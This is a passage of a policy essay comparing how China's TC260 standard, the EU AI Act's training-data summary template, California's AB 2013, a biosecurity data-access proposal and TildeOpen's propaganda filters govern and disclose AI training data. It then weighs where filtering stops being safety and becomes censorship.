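The standard succeeds *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. Both documents have the same 5%, 96% and 98% figures and, apart from small changes in wording, the same list of risks.

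The 2024 document banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. The 2025 standard has no such clause in its section on training data, so on paper a company could now sample a blocked foreign website and use it if it stayed below 5%. In practice the change may be small, because the list of risks still includes anything else that Chinese law prohibits, and a second standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers training data in more detail. Both standards came into force on the same day. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a translation of a draft of the second standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET had not found a public copy of the full final text when it published the translation.

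The second difference is legal form. In 2024 the list of risks was in a normative appendix, so it was part of the requirements. In 2025 it became an appendix "for reference", and the 96% and 98% pass rates moved to another reference appendix. The list has lost little of its importance, because the main text still uses it to define illegal and unhealthy information and still contains the 5% threshold.

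The State Administration for Market Regulation issued this as a recommended standard, but it also supports the government's filing and registration of AI services, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. How strictly they do so is uncertain. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the introduction to its translation of the final standard, questions whether the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

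### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but it does not list opinions they must exclude. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The requirement covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and applies to open-source models too. It does not cover text that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

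Developers have to give different amounts of detail for different kinds of data:

- **Public datasets:** the name of each large dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest.
- **Scraped websites:** the largest 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the largest 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
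- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has licences from rightsholders, and for what type of data, such as text or video.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if the datasets are publicly known, otherwise a general description.
- **User data and machine-written data:** whether the developer used them, with some information about the services or models they came from.

The European Commission lets developers report the size of their text training data as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens fall in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion. The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources.

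Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to check these summaries and demand corrections, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

### California's law

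California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since 1 January 2022 and offered to Californians, with exceptions for uses such as national security. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material.

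Developers also have to state whether they cleaned or modified the datasets, and for what purpose. This can help reveal political filtering, because a developer that removed partisan websites would have to say that it modified the data and why. But the law doesn't prescribe a detailed template, so a developer might describe such a filter only as an effort to improve quality. The law also has no penalty of its own.

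### What a summary can show about political balance

An EU summary may not be enough to show whether a model learned equally from the left and the right. It might list the domains of both a socialist magazine and a conservative one, which would show that the developer used text from both, but not how much of it survived filtering or how often the developer repeated it. A magazine outside the largest 10% of domains might not appear at all.

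Domains are also a poor guide to content. Most of the text that Waight and colleagues traced to Chinese state-coordinated media was outside known government and news domains, so a reader who searched a summary for those domains would miss it.

Philosophy would be even harder to check, because much of it is in books. If a developer licensed a publisher's catalogue, the reader would learn that it had licensed some text, but not whether that text included Marx, Hayek or both. A summary that names a public collection of books is more helpful, because the reader can look up what is in it.

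Filtering would be only partly visible under the EU template. Its section on removing illegal content, such as terrorist material, requires only a general description and excludes other choices about data selection. A developer that uses part of a large public dataset must also describe in general terms how it chose that part. This could reveal a political filter, but probably not which documents it removed.

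Ceron and colleagues could measure the political slant of training data because they had the documents. A summary of the data cannot replace such an audit, but it can help an auditor decide where to start. The European Commission expects summaries to help researchers study a model's limitations and help companies judge the diversity of its data. Summaries can do this better for languages and types of source than for the opinions in the data.

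### Graded access to biological data

Disclosure could make dangerous data easier to find, and excluding the data from one model leaves it available to everyone else. Researchers writing in *Science* in February 2026 proposed a different approach called Biosecurity Data Levels. It is based on biosafety levels, which determine the precautions a laboratory has to take with a pathogen.

The proposal has five levels, from 0 to 4. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open to everyone. The higher levels would cover the data most likely to help an AI model predict or design dangerous traits in viruses, and the access rules would become stricter at each level. At level 4, approved researchers would have to work in secure computing environments.

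The main concern is specialised biological models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of prose. A sequence alone does not show how easily a virus spreads, but a model trained on thousands of variants, each paired with a measurement of how well it spreads, could learn to predict the effect of a new mutation. Few laboratories can produce such data, so controlling it at the source may be practical, unlike controlling ordinary web text.

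Under this scheme, a vaccine laboratory could apply for the data and train a model on it. But someone still has to decide which level each dataset belongs to, and a dataset that is already on many computers is hard to restrict. The scheme was not designed to address political text and would do nothing about it.

### TildeOpen and Russian propaganda

The hardest case is an open-weight model that the Latvian company Tilde trained with EU support. The model, described in *TildeOpen LLM*, has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages. Its developers used two filters to try to keep Russian state propaganda out of it.

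The first removed whole websites in every language. Its blocklists included domains that the developers describe as sanctioned under EU law, and others that Latvia's broadcasting regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, has restricted. The developers say compliance is a legal obligation, not an editorial choice, and claim that the Latvian decisions are binding across the EU. But the EU measures they cite prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and the paper doesn't explain why training a model on it would count as either.

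The second filter applied only to Russian-language text, and no law required it. After the first filter, the developers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. They sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters, using a statistical method that groups documents by the words they tend to share. They deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, more than any other human language except English, German, French and Polish.

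This filter selects by topic, so it cannot distinguish support for the war from opposition to it. An article by an exiled Russian journalist about war crimes would contain many of the same words as a state newspaper's article about the same battle, so the filter could have removed both.

### Protecting users

The developers mainly argue that the Russian state had already filtered the text. In 2022, Russia made public opposition to the war a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and in 2023 it widened its restrictions on speech about LGBT subjects. The Russian text that remains online therefore probably reflects the state's position far more than a free debate would. The developers kept text on these topics in other languages because they believe people writing in those languages can express a range of opinions.

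If they are right, leaving the Russian text alone would not have been neutral, because it would have let one government's censorship determine what the model learned. Waight and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, since training on scripted Chinese news made a model's answers more favourable to China. A user who asks about the war in Russian cannot easily tell that the model learned mostly from people who could be jailed for disagreeing with the government.

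The size of the filters' benefit is unknown. The developers did not test the model for political bias, because they found no suitable tests for most of its languages, and they could not afford to train a second model without the filters. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that they may have lost social and cultural nuances from sources such as forums.

### One government's list

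The opposing argument starts with the fact that a Latvian regulator made the decisions, and it restricts websites to protect Latvia's own media environment. Once developers use its list to filter a model's training data, the list also affects users in Serbia, Turkey and anywhere else people download the weights. Those users can't vote in Latvian elections, and they can undo the block in their copy only by training the model further on the missing text.

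The topic filter may also make answers one-sided in a different way. Most of the model's information about the war would come from text in other languages, including Latvian, Polish and Ukrainian. A Russian speaker in Riga might get answers that reflect the views of those countries, even though the filter was meant to restore a fair debate.

Critics of such filters worry most about the precedent. Under both China's 2024 document and TildeOpen's first filter, developers remove from the training data websites that a government has blocked for human readers. Anyone who defends TildeOpen's filter but objects to China's document needs a reason other than preferring one government to the other.

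### What separates a safety rule from censorship

Published criteria can help readers judge a filter, but they don't show exactly what it removes. China's standard is public and more detailed than most Western companies' descriptions of their filters. But "harming the national image" is so vague that a company can't know in advance which articles count, so its safest choice is to remove too much. *TildeOpen LLM* names the subjects its topic filter removed, which lets readers object to the choice, but does not list the deleted documents.

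The two cases differ more clearly in whether a decision can be appealed. The broadcaster RT France challenged the EU's ban in 2022 and lost, but the EU had to defend the ban in court. The Chinese standard requires channels for user complaints and intellectual property complaints, but gives websites no procedure for contesting their rejection as sources. There is no appeal against TildeOpen's topic filter either. Even a successful appeal would not change a model that had already been trained, unless the developer trained it again.

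An independent audit could test whether a filter removes what its makers intended. For TildeOpen, Russian-speaking reviewers from several countries could read 400 of the deleted documents without knowing where they came from. If 350 repeated the state's position, the filter would look like a rough but reasonable defence against propaganda. If 200 were family histories, memoirs or criticism of the war, the developers would have deleted much of the debate they wanted to protect. The Chinese standard provides for outside assessors who check whether a company has removed enough, but an audit for censorship would also have to count the documents it should have kept.

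The most important difference between rules is whether they target hazardous knowledge or opinions. A rule against hazardous knowledge can rely on experts. Virologists who disagree about politics can still agree that a method makes a virus spread more easily, and they can test the claim. But whether an article harms a nation's image depends on what the reader thinks of the government, so a rule against opinions gives whoever applies it power over a political argument in which they may have a stake. That power is greatest when a government bans criticism of itself, as China's does.

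State propaganda falls between the two. A claim that soldiers burned an effigy is false whatever one thinks of the war, and a filter for fabricated stories could rely on evidence. TildeOpen's first filter comes closer to such a filter because it targets outlets that spread propaganda for a government, although those outlets also publish true reports and lawful opinions. Its second filter removed whole subjects in one language, which makes it harder to defend as a safety measure, even if one accepts everything its developers write about Russian censorship.
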